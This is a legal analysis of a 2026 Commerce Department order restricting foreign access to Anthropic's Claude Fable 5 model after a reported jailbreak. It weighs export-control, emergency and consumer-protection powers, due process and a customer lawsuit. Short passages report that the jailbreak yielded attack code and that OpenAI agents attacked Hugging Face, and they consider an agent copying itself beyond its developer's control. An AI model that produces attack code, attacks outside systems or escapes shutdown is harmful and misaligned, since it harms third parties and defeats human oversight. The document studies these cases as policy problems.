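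The exemption matters because Amazon's researchers mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws and test repairs. Their one piece of exploit code is more likely to be subject to control. Even if it is, the argument covers only particular answers, and most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not mention individual answers, and that answers a model has not yet given look like the "potential access" that BIS says is not a release.

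If using a model counts as an export, the duty to get a licence could extend well beyond the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers to check for foreign staff who used the models indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated agent that forwarded their requests. A bank in Ohio could then need a licence because a Canadian employee used a product that includes Fable 5.

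### Whether the order could cover every foreign national

The military-intelligence regulation concerns certain countries, but the order covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the regulation this way, though it accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

The government's best reply is that nobody can tell who is behind an account. A Chinese intelligence officer could easily evade a ban limited to China by using a shell company in Singapore and a stolen identity. According to Axios, when Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June, he wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. This suggests that the department saw the problem this way.

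This reply has some merit, but it would apply to almost any online service, since almost any could have a disguised foreign user. An intelligence officer who can pose as a Singaporean can also pose as an American, and the order did not cover Americans. If the mere possibility of disguise is enough, the regulation's list of countries no longer limits anything.

The section on emerging technology helps the government more, since it isn't tied to the same list of countries, but it requires an interagency and public-notice process before Commerce identifies a technology for control. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked whether Commerce had followed that process. S&P Global quotes the head of BIS as saying that the law required no interagency review.

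The members also asked whether other public models had the worrying capability. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks starts with the same comparison. The alternative is to treat a sensitive capability as enough to justify a restriction, whatever other models can do. Hoefer thinks critics underrate this approach, since a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread. It is also easier to apply because officials don't need to know what every rival model can do, but it would cover nearly every frontier model.

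The order's legal basis was therefore strongest where it affected the fewest people. Commerce could probably require a licence before Anthropic gave its foreign employees the weights, and it has a reasonable case for controlling specified answers, such as working attack code, for users linked to the listed countries. Requiring a licence for every foreign conversation with Fable 5, on any subject, depends on both a new reading of "release" and a very broad reading of "risk of diversion".

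### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have settled much of this by letting BIS regulate remote access. The vote was 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The sponsors were mainly concerned about chips, because Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American processors were renting time on them in other countries' data centres. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga said in the debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). But one supporter, Representative Michael Baumgartner, also gave the example of adversaries using tools designed for offensive cyber operations, which is close to what worried officials about Fable 5.

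The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* covers controlled items in general, not only chips. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network, from a different location, if the Commerce secretary decides that the item's use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The person's access must be at least negligent. Commerce would have to keep two committees of Congress informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

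If the bill had been law in June, the government would hardly have needed the arguments about distillation and "release". It would still have had to show that a model is a covered item, and the secretary would have had to make a finding about the danger of its use. Baumgartner told the House that the bill was about users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition uses only the words "a foreign person", so the bill could have supported a worldwide order.

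Critics of the June letter use the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power. That evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, because legislators often pass bills to clear up doubt, and one chamber's vote doesn't change the law. One sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told the House that the existing rules do not apply to remote access, but another, Representative Gabe Amo, said only that they do not "explicitly" cover it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had lobbied for the bill, which is more awkward for the government because agencies seldom ask Congress for powers they already have.

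The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026) and was still a proposal in mid-November, according to WilmerHale. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced their own version the previous December (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Their version covers only cloud infrastructure, and *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, says it defines that term too narrowly even for rented chips. A law written that way might not cover a finished model sold through an API.

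Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses. Part of the idea may still become law through the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the AI Overwatch Act to that bill. The report says the act includes language backed by McCormick on Chinese firms' remote use of chips. That language covers access to chips in overseas data centres, so it would not settle whether using Claude is an export.

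### What happened to the control on model weights

For a while, the United States had a published export control on model weights. In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The control, number 4E091 on BIS's list, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the three states later used in their safety laws.

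Commentators writing in June 2026 disagreed about whether this control still existed. Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump rescinded the rule as soon as he took office, and Harvard Law Review dated the rescission to May 2025. But Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that BIS was not enforcing the control.

Reddie was right. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule formally rescinded the old one and removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026.

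When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, BIS's regulations still contained a control on the weights of large unpublished models, but he didn't rely on it. Using it would have been embarrassing after his department had publicly disowned the rule, and a control on weights would not have stopped ordinary customers from using Fable 5.

The November rule replaces the old controls with narrower ones on chips. National Law Review (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips are going to a data centre that sells more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS can also send "is informed" letters under the new rule.

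BIS attached the licence requirement to chips that physically leave the country, which are clearly exports. It can't use the same approach for Fable 5 running on a server in Virginia, so the rule is narrower than the power over remote access that BIS had asked Congress for, although WilmerHale reads it partly as that power. The rule could still matter when a model runs on American chips overseas, because BIS says in the preamble that the control extends to data centres whose customers supply models to Chinese companies.

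BIS also now maintains that a 2023 chip rule covered such rentals all along. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, with some sarcasm, that many companies had understood that rule differently. In its press release on the new rule (BIS, 2026), the bureau describes the new rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Companies can therefore rely less on BIS's past advice to predict what it will treat as an export than they could before June.

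The rule left model access alone, and the government now has less published law on weights than it had in June. Mayer Brown suggests filling the gap with 0Y521, a temporary category that BIS keeps for items it wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. If officials worked out which technical features make a model dangerous, they could publish them there, and every developer could check its models against the same description.

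### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate many dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. The Treasury uses it to run most American sanctions. Its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, as the Harvard Law Review notes, so the "release" problem largely does not arise under IEEPA.

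However, IEEPA has an exception for "informational materials", which protects the flow of publications, films and similar works across borders. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The exception arguably also covers a model that writes essays and answers questions, and a customer suing over the June order has made that argument. The government would have a better case if it restricted only working attack code.

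The Supreme Court has also become less willing to find new powers in IEEPA. In February 2026 it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The ruling did not affect the power to block transactions, so the government can still sanction a foreign hacking group. But if the government used the act against an American company's chatbot for the first time, it would have to explain in court how that differed from imposing tariffs.

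A related set of Commerce rules, based on a 2019 order that President Trump issued under IEEPA, covers technology from foreign adversaries in information technology supply chains. In June 2024, Commerce used the rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans, and gave existing customers about a hundred days to replace it. The rules would suit a dangerous Chinese model that American firms were using. They don't suit the June order on Claude, which was meant to protect American technology from foreigners.

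### Powers over domestic companies

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of others and direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. An administration could try to use it to reserve a model for organisations that defend critical infrastructure, much as Lutnick's June list of approved users did. But the act is meant to secure enough of something the country needs. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before using the act to control its distribution in the civilian market, and Fable 5 was not scarce but, if anything, too easy to get.

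The act's power to demand information from industry is more useful. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An official could use this power to get a company's records of an incident. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a government lawyer would first have to check that the relevant part was in force.

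Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever the customer's nationality, and can ask a federal judge for an emergency injunction. In December 2023, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, though Rite Aid had already stopped using its system by 2020.

To use this law against Fable 5, the commission would have needed evidence that Anthropic misled customers about its safeguards, or that the model caused substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the model's benefits. One unpublished jailbreak with no known victims would probably not have been enough. The commission would have a much better case against a company that kept advertising strong protections after learning they had failed.

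The last option is to ask the company to act voluntarily, as officials did with both Anthropic and OpenAI in June. A request can cover Americans, take effect within hours and be as precise as the company's engineers can make it. The company can refuse, though that is harder when officials are ready to issue an export-control letter.

### Comparing the powers

The times below are rough estimates that assume officials already have the evidence they need.

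| Power | Speed | Whom it reaches | What officials must show | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Hours | One company's dealings with foreigners | Unacceptable risk of diversion to a listed use or user | Limited |
| Published export control | Days to months | Everyone who exports the item | A technical description of the item, and why it is sensitive | Limited, but the criteria are public |
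| IEEPA sanctions | Days, if an emergency is already in force | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | A serious foreign threat, and no informational-materials problem | Courts, usually deferential |
| Supply-chain rules | Months | Foreign adversaries' technology used in the US | The foreign link and the risk | The company can answer first, and sue later |
| Defense Production Act | Days to weeks | Companies in the US | A national-defence need | Courts, usually deferential |
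| Consumer-protection law | Weeks for an injunction, years for a full case | Companies selling to the public | Deception, or substantial harm | A judge decides before an injunction binds |
| Informal request | Hours | Whoever the company agrees to cover | Nothing | Almost none |

The quickest powers also have the least outside oversight, which makes them tempting in an emergency. The table leaves out purchasing bans because they affect only the use of a model by the government and its contractors.

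### A jailbreak of a model sold through an API

If a laboratory confirms that a new jailbreak gets working attack code from a model, and that no other public model provides that code, officials should probably start by asking the developer to block the technique and tighten its filters for related questions. This can protect people from American criminals as well as foreign spies, and it doesn't affect most customers.

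If the developer refuses, an "is informed" letter could cover the dangerous answers and users linked to the listed countries. Anthropic already refused to sell to China, so a letter that only repeated that ban would achieve little. Disguised accounts are the harder problem, so the letter could make the licence depend on better identity checks for anyone who wants advanced cybersecurity help. This would give officials a clearer legal basis than they had in June and let the developer keep serving everybody else.

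No version of the letter could have stopped Americans from using the jailbreak. A developer with reliable nationality checks could have obeyed the June order in full and still left the jailbreak available to criminals in the United States. Closing that gap properly would take a new statute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for one days before the letter arrived. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that an outside assessment finds unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism.

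### Stolen weights

Export law fits stolen weights much better in theory, because the thief takes the technology itself. It is less useful in practice, because whoever has the copy is unlikely to apply for a licence. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) notes that orders may fail if they are issued once outsiders have a model's weights.

Officials would do better to target the people who hold and use the copy. Prosecutors can charge the thieves, and the Treasury can use IEEPA to freeze their assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. If a foreign company built a product on the stolen model and sold it in the United States, officials could use the supply-chain rules to ban it, although this would probably take months.

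Now that 4E091 has been removed, no published entry requires a licence for weights as such. If an insider hands the weights to an ordinary Chinese software company with no known military connection, prosecutors may therefore have more trouble showing an export violation, though they can still charge theft of trade secrets. BIS could impose a licence requirement by writing to the few developers with the most capable models or by publishing a new control, but it would have to do so before the weights are transferred.

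### An agent that attacks outside systems

None of these powers would have fit the July attack on Hugging Face well. OpenAI's agents were attacking an American company, so there was no obvious export. Nobody was selling the agents to the public, which would make a consumer-protection case difficult, and no foreign adversary was involved. Officials needed OpenAI to stop the agents and hand over the logs.

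Once officials know which developer is running the agents, their best tool is a telephone call to that developer. The developer can shut down its test faster than any agency can obtain an order, and it has strong reason to do so when its agents are breaking into another company. If the developer withheld the logs, officials might be able to obtain them under the Defense Production Act, and prosecutors investigating a computer crime could seek a warrant or subpoena for them.

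Stopping an agent is harder if it has copied itself onto other people's machines, because the developer may no longer be able to switch it off. The nearest precedent is from April 2021, when the FBI got a court's permission to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned American computers whose owners had not removed it. A judge could authorise something similar for a rogue agent on American machines. For copies abroad, officials would need help from foreign governments. Export law might apply to those copies, but it would help little, because the company would have exported its model by accident and would already be trying to get it back.

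## Acting without ordinary procedure, and challenging the order in court

Commerce probably broke no procedural statute when it issued the June order without publishing a proposal or giving Anthropic a hearing. Several rules let a US agency act first and hear objections later, and the one for export controls is the broadest. The Constitution still applied, but the only customer known to have sued over the order dropped its case before any judge ruled, because Commerce lifted the order a week after the customer filed.

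### Rules that take effect without notice

The good cause exception, in 5 U.S.C. § 553, lets an agency skip advance notice and public comment when these are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must state in the rule that it found good cause and briefly explain why. It can also waive, for good cause, the usual thirty-day wait between publishing a final rule and enforcing it.

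Notice is impracticable if the harm would happen while the agency was collecting comments. It is unnecessary if the rule is so minor that nobody would bother to comment. It is contrary to the public interest if the announcement itself would do damage, as when news of a coming price cap leads shops to raise their prices first. Officials could have argued in June that a public proposal to restrict Fable 5 would lead hostile users to exploit it before the restriction took effect.

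Courts read the exception strictly. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, says judges should accept it only reluctantly. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the court threw out a rule that the Environmental Protection Agency had rushed out to help one engine maker that could not meet a pollution standard. In *Sorenson v. FCC* (2014), the Federal Communications Commission said a fund for telephone captioning was about to run out of money, but it lost because it had no figures to show this.

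Agencies do win when the danger is specific. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the same court accepted rules that were issued without notice after the September 2001 attacks and let officials cancel the licences of pilots they considered a security threat. In 2022, the Supreme Court accepted a vaccination rule for health workers because officials had found that issuing it before winter would save lives, although they had spent two months writing it. A rule restricting an AI model would need similar support. A warning that a worse jailbreak may be coming would probably fail on its own, but a test in which the model wrote working attack code that no rival could match might succeed.

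An agency that has good cause often issues an interim final rule, which binds people immediately while the agency takes comments and decides whether to revise it. BIS has used interim final rules for major chip controls and for the AI Diffusion Rule. Once drafted, such a rule is nearly as fast as a letter, and competitors can read it. In June the drafting would have been the hard part, because Commerce would have had to describe the dangerous capability in words that applied to every developer.

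Under the military and foreign affairs exception, the government can issue a rule without notice if the rule involves one of those functions. The exception could cover almost anything that crosses a border, so some courts ask the government to show that public comment would have had clearly undesirable international consequences. Federal judges used this reasoning to reject the first Trump administration's claim that it could change asylum rules without notice.

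### Orders to a single company

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets few steps for an agency's order to a single company, unless another statute requires a formal hearing. Before suspending a licence, however, an agency must normally give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it. The agency may skip these steps if the violation was wilful or if public health or safety requires it.

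That rule would have been little use to Anthropic, which held no licence for Fable 5 because none was required before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. A company in a regulated trade can therefore have a stronger right to a warning than one whose product the government has never regulated.

So even under the ordinary rules, Commerce could have argued that it owed Anthropic little procedure before sending the letter. The exemption for export controls mattered more after the letter was sent, because it also removed the ordinary route to court.

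### The export-control exemption

One sentence of 50 U.S.C. § 4821 (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024) exempts Commerce's work under the 2018 export-control act from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings, licences and judicial review. The main exception is for civil penalties. If Anthropic had defied the letter and Commerce had tried to fine it, the company would have had a right to a formal hearing, but it had no such right before Commerce imposed the requirement.

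Congress first wrote a broad APA exemption into export-control law in 1949. According to *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that studies how agencies work, Congress justified the exemption on the grounds that the controls were meant to be a temporary extension of wartime emergency measures and were closely tied to foreign policy. By 1991 the controls had lasted more than forty years. The National Academies found that the export act then in force was the only major export-control statute exempt from APA judicial review.

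The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) urged Congress to repeal the export control exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It argued that much of the Commerce Department's export work resembled other licensing, and that the APA already had exceptions for military and foreign affairs. Exporters often could not learn why Commerce had refused them or predict what it would do next. ACUS accepted that judges would still give officials great latitude on security, but thought judges could usefully check the facts and the law. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the export control statute in 2018.

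Anthropic lost the ability to bring the APA's most useful claim, that an agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious". A judge hearing such a claim reviews the agency's records to decide whether its reasons make sense. The reasons must also be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason appeared to be contrived. Anthropic had an obvious basis for the same argument, because Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence in the June letter while other officials told reporters about a jailbreak. The two reasons may be compatible, since a jailbroken model would be more useful to a foreign spy. But under § 4821 Commerce did not have to explain the difference to a judge.

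The exemption also weakens the objection that Commerce skipped the interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies. Courts ordinarily cancel an action when an agency skips a legally required step. But a challenger who can't sue under the APA must show something closer to open defiance of the statute.

BIS's regulations still let people appeal many of its decisions within the department, to the under secretary who runs the bureau. If that route was open to Anthropic, the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, would have had to decide whether to overrule a letter signed by his boss.

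An earlier export law set firmer deadlines for appeals by exporters suspected of an imminent violation. According to the text on Justia, a company could appeal a temporary order denying its export privileges to an administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency. The judge had ten working days to make a recommendation, and the secretary had five more to decide. For an appeal filed on 12 June 2026, the final deadline would have fallen in early July. Commerce had lifted its order by then, but it would have had to defend the order in writing while the models were off.

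### Taking first and hearing later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and § 4821 cannot remove that protection. Due process usually requires notice and some kind of hearing before the government acts, but the Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions for emergencies.

The classic case is *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). The city told a warehouse company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that inspectors said had rotted. When the company refused, officials blocked its deliveries. The Court held that the city could seize and destroy bad food without a hearing, since people might be poisoned in the meantime. But the owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would have to prove that the food had been unfit to eat.

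The right to sue is the more important part of this arrangement because it gives inspectors, who might have to pay for good poultry, a reason to check it first. The June order created no similar incentive. The federal government is generally immune from suits for damages unless Congress has agreed to them, and an exception to that consent for officials' policy judgments would probably have blocked a claim here. If the order was a mistake, Anthropic and its customers would most likely have borne the loss.

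*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gave courts a general test. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a hearing beforehand. The Court weighed:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the procedure would produce a wrong result, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards

Eldridge lost. He had been able to see the evidence and answer it in writing, and he would get a full hearing later, with back payments if he won.

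The closest case to the June order is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews such deals for security risks, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the court ruled that it could still review the procedure. It held that Ralls had a right to notice, to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond to that evidence, but not to see classified material.

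### The three factors and the June order

Anthropic would first have to show that it lost something the Fifth Amendment protects. The government would cite old rulings that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners. Anthropic would reply that it lost existing contracts, many of them with Americans, and a product it was already selling. *Ralls* helps Anthropic because the company in that case also already held property when the government intervened.

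**The private interest** was large because Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models and could not let its own foreign staff use them. The government could answer that the company kept selling its older models and that Commerce never told it to cut off Americans. The second reply is weak because the ninety-minute deadline left no time to separate foreign users from Americans.

Anthropic's case is strongest on **the risk of error**. The company had received only verbal evidence by the evening of the order. With a written description of the fault and two or three days to answer, it could have run its comparison with other models before the shutdown.

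But officials say they did not rely on one company's word. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, according to S&P Global. He said the government had evaluated the risk of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI had tested the bypass before 5:21 p.m. on Friday and found it dangerous, the risk of error was much lower than critics assume. Commerce has not published such a test, and CAISI's later praise for the old safeguards, as Anthropic reports it, makes it less likely that CAISI found the bypass dangerous.

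**The government's interest** was as serious as any if officials were right. A foreign intelligence service that obtained attack tools from Fable 5 could keep them after the fault was repaired. Warning Anthropic also carried some risk, since news of the bypass might have leaked. But officials had known about the bypass since Thursday at the latest, and by their own account they spent hours on Friday asking the company to withdraw the model. They could have sent it a page of reasons in that time.

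Sharing the evidence would also have done little harm. The central document was a private company's research paper, which Anthropic soon gave to an outside expert. Any intelligence about a China-linked group may well have been classified, but under *Ralls* the government could have withheld it.

A court would probably have excused the government for not holding a hearing before it sent the letter. Judges seldom order the government to wait when it claims an imminent threat to security, and *Ralls* was less urgent because it involved a wind farm, which could not be moved. The case against the government grows stronger with each day after 12 June that it withheld its unclassified evidence. Commerce could reply that the meetings from Monday 15 June were the hearing, and perhaps a better one than a judge would have held. That would be a good answer if officials used those meetings to tell Anthropic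 what they had found. If they mainly discussed the terms for restoring the models, Anthropic was negotiating without having seen the evidence.

### What a challenger can still argue

When ordinary judicial review is unavailable, a challenger can still argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers. The D.C. Circuit allowed such a challenge in an export case, *Dart v. United States* (1988). An official had reversed a ruling that cleared an exporter, although the statute allowed him only to affirm, modify or vacate it. The court held that the ban on review did not prevent it from reviewing such a plain violation.

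But the violation has to be plain. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", the long throw that a losing American football team tries at the end of a game. Whether using Fable 5 counts as an export is hard to settle, which tends to favour the government here. A challenger would have a stronger argument that the order was too broad, because the military-intelligence regulation concerns certain countries and the order covered everyone. Gizmodo quotes a more modest argument to similar effect from Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who said the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

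Constitutional claims also remain available, since courts will not assume that Congress meant to block them unless it says so clearly. Besides due process, a challenger could invoke **free speech**. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A challenger could argue that it also protects a model's answers, or rely on Americans' right to receive information. If a court agreed, the licence requirement would be hard to defend, because a government that requires a licence for speech must set clear standards, decide quickly and allow prompt court review. Lutnick's letter offered none of these. The government would reply that it was controlling what a tool can do rather than any opinion. It would also cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision to uphold the law forcing TikTok's Chinese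 owner to sell the app or see it banned.

To win a **retaliation** claim, Anthropic would have to show that officials would not have acted if it had not publicly criticized the government. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic was already suing the administration over the Pentagon's blacklisting, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The EFF, a civil-liberties group that had backed Anthropic in the blacklisting case, accused the administration of repeatedly singling out one company.

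That evidence is suggestive but thin. Hegseth runs the Pentagon, so his pleasure is weak evidence of why Lutnick signed a letter at Commerce. The warning came from Amazon, which loses money when Anthropic does. Two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and they lifted the order on Anthropic after eighteen days. Internal emails would be better evidence, but Anthropic would see them only if a court let the case go far enough.

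### Who can sue, and how quickly

A plaintiff must have an actual injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. Anthropic easily qualified, but it chose to negotiate. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that on the day a customer sued, Anthropic's spokesperson was still saying that the company was "grateful to the administration". A developer that will need the government's goodwill for its next model has more to lose by suing than its customers do.

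Customers also have a weaker position, because the letter did not address them and the government can say that Anthropic chose to cut off American users. But the Supreme Court has accepted that a plaintiff can sue over the predictable effect of a government action on someone else's choices. A customer with foreign employees has a simpler case, because the order covered those employees directly. The case is stronger if the employer is American, since foreigners abroad generally cannot claim First Amendment rights.

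To get the models back quickly, a customer would ask for a temporary restraining order. This lasts up to fourteen days, with one possible extension of the same length, and a judge can grant it within hours. A preliminary injunction can last until the end of the case but takes longer to get. For either, the plaintiff must show that:

- it will probably win
- it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime
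- the balance of hardship favours it
- an order would serve the public interest

Lost money rarely counts as irreparable harm, because a court can usually award it later. The D.C. Circuit makes an exception when the loss threatens a company's existence, and some judges make another when government immunity would prevent the company from ever recovering the money. The public-interest test is harder to meet here, because to block the order a judge would have to put a company's product schedule ahead of a government warning about foreign intelligence services.

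A customer that won in court might also have obtained relief only for itself. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that judges generally may not issue injunctions that protect people outside the case. Courts can still cancel an unlawful agency action for everyone under the APA, but § 4821 makes that remedy doubtful for export controls. A judge might therefore have ordered the government to let Anthropic serve only that customer, which Anthropic could have done without checking the nationality of millions of users.

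### The Legion case

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for lawyers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, so its injury did not result only from Anthropic's decision to cut off everyone. It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

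Legion argued that the order went beyond every statute the government could rely on. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political importance. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) considers this Legion's most consequential argument, because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's ruling against the tariffs in February. Whether the government can switch off leading AI models looks like a major question. The government would probably have replied that Congress deliberately writes national security laws broadly.

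Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", which fit the D.C. Circuit's exception for businesses in danger of closing. It would have had some difficulty proving this, because Fable 5 had been on general sale for only three days when Anthropic switched it off, and the older Anthropic models that customers had relied on until that week still worked. Legion's better argument was that its competitors might catch up while its Canadian engineers sat idle, but every other customer had also lost Fable 5.

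Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). A judge had little chance to rule before Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. Even if Legion had asked for a preliminary injunction when it sued, the government's reply would not have been due until around that day under the court's local rules. The government's deadline to answer the complaint, ordinarily sixty days, would have fallen in late August. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had given up its claims.

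Legion could have tried to continue its suit. Federal courts do not decide disputes that are over, but they make an exception when the government voluntarily stops a challenged action and might repeat it. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the FBI had taken him off it, because the bureau had not shown that it would never put him back for the same reasons. Lutnick's letter of 30 June would have helped Legion, since he expressly kept the power to reimpose the controls. But Legion was a small company whose software was working again, so it had little reason to pay lawyers to argue about a second order that might never come.

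Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said afterwards that the case "was never just about Legion", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. She said the question was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. No court has answered that question. A plaintiff who withdraws so early can normally sue again, but Legion would need a new restriction to challenge.

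The government had been negotiating with Anthropic for more than a week before Legion sued, so it may not have lifted the order to avoid a ruling. A restriction that lasts two or three weeks will usually end before a judge decides whether it was lawful, unless somebody asks for emergency relief in the first few days.

### Questions from Congress

Congress can ask questions without waiting for a lawsuit. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four House members asked Lutnick twelve questions. Answers to several would have settled disputed facts. The members asked when any official first raised concerns with Anthropic and through what channel, whether anyone asked the company to pause or repair the model before the order, and whether the company saw the order's factual basis. They also asked who could restore access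 and by what criteria, and whether other developers had received similar letters. They offered to discuss secret material in a classified meeting.

Duncan (2026) wrote in the Washington Post that day that the government had not officially explained its action. The members wanted a reply by 26 June. Lutnick sent a letter on that date, but it was to Anthropic and partly lifted the order. Commerce does not appear to have published an answer to the twelve questions.

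Kessler testified in July that BIS does not necessarily consult other departments on "is informed" letters as it does on licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. The government can therefore stop a company from selling a product worldwide with less outside advice than it gets before licensing the export of a single machine. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary framework, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials were making major policy in private letters to single companies rather than in rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

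The law gives Congress little advance notice of such letters. The president must tell two committees before amending the export regulations, but a letter to one company does not amend them. The U.S. Code also requires Commerce to report to Congress each year on its export controls, including their effect on American technological leadership. The report due by 31 December 2026 covers the fiscal year of the June order, so Lutnick could have to discuss the order about six months after it ended.

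### Whether courts should defer

There is a serious case for leaving decisions like this to the executive branch. Officials may have intelligence that a judge cannot safely discuss in open court. They can act on a Friday evening and correct a mistake faster than an appeals court can schedule an argument, as they arguably did in June. A judge who wrongly restores a dangerous model might cause irreversible harm. For these reasons, courts usually accept the government's predictions about threats. A divided D.C. Circuit panel did so in September in one of Anthropic's suits over its blacklisting, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

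It makes sense for a court to defer to expertise only if someone has used that expertise. Outsiders cannot check whether anyone did in the June case, because the technical evaluation Kessler mentioned is not public. Rasser complains that outcomes now depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". That is a little unfair to Amazon, whose finding was real, but a rival could use the same route to report an exaggerated finding, and the accused company would have trouble answering a report it had not seen.

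Secrecy can also hide simple mistakes. In 2004 an FBI agent misread the instructions on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Stanford doctoral student, on the No Fly List. The error could have been found quickly if she had been shown the form, but the government fought her lawsuit for years, partly by claiming that the evidence was too secret to disclose. In 2014 a judge ordered the government to correct its records.

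Favouritism is harder to detect, because a private letter to one company leaves nothing to compare it with. Just Security noted in June that Commerce could end the speculation about its motives by publishing the threat it saw, the steps needed to fix it and whether other models had the same weakness. Publishing this would have been in the department's interest if it was treating companies evenly, but the exemption meant that it never had to produce the records that would show any favouritism.

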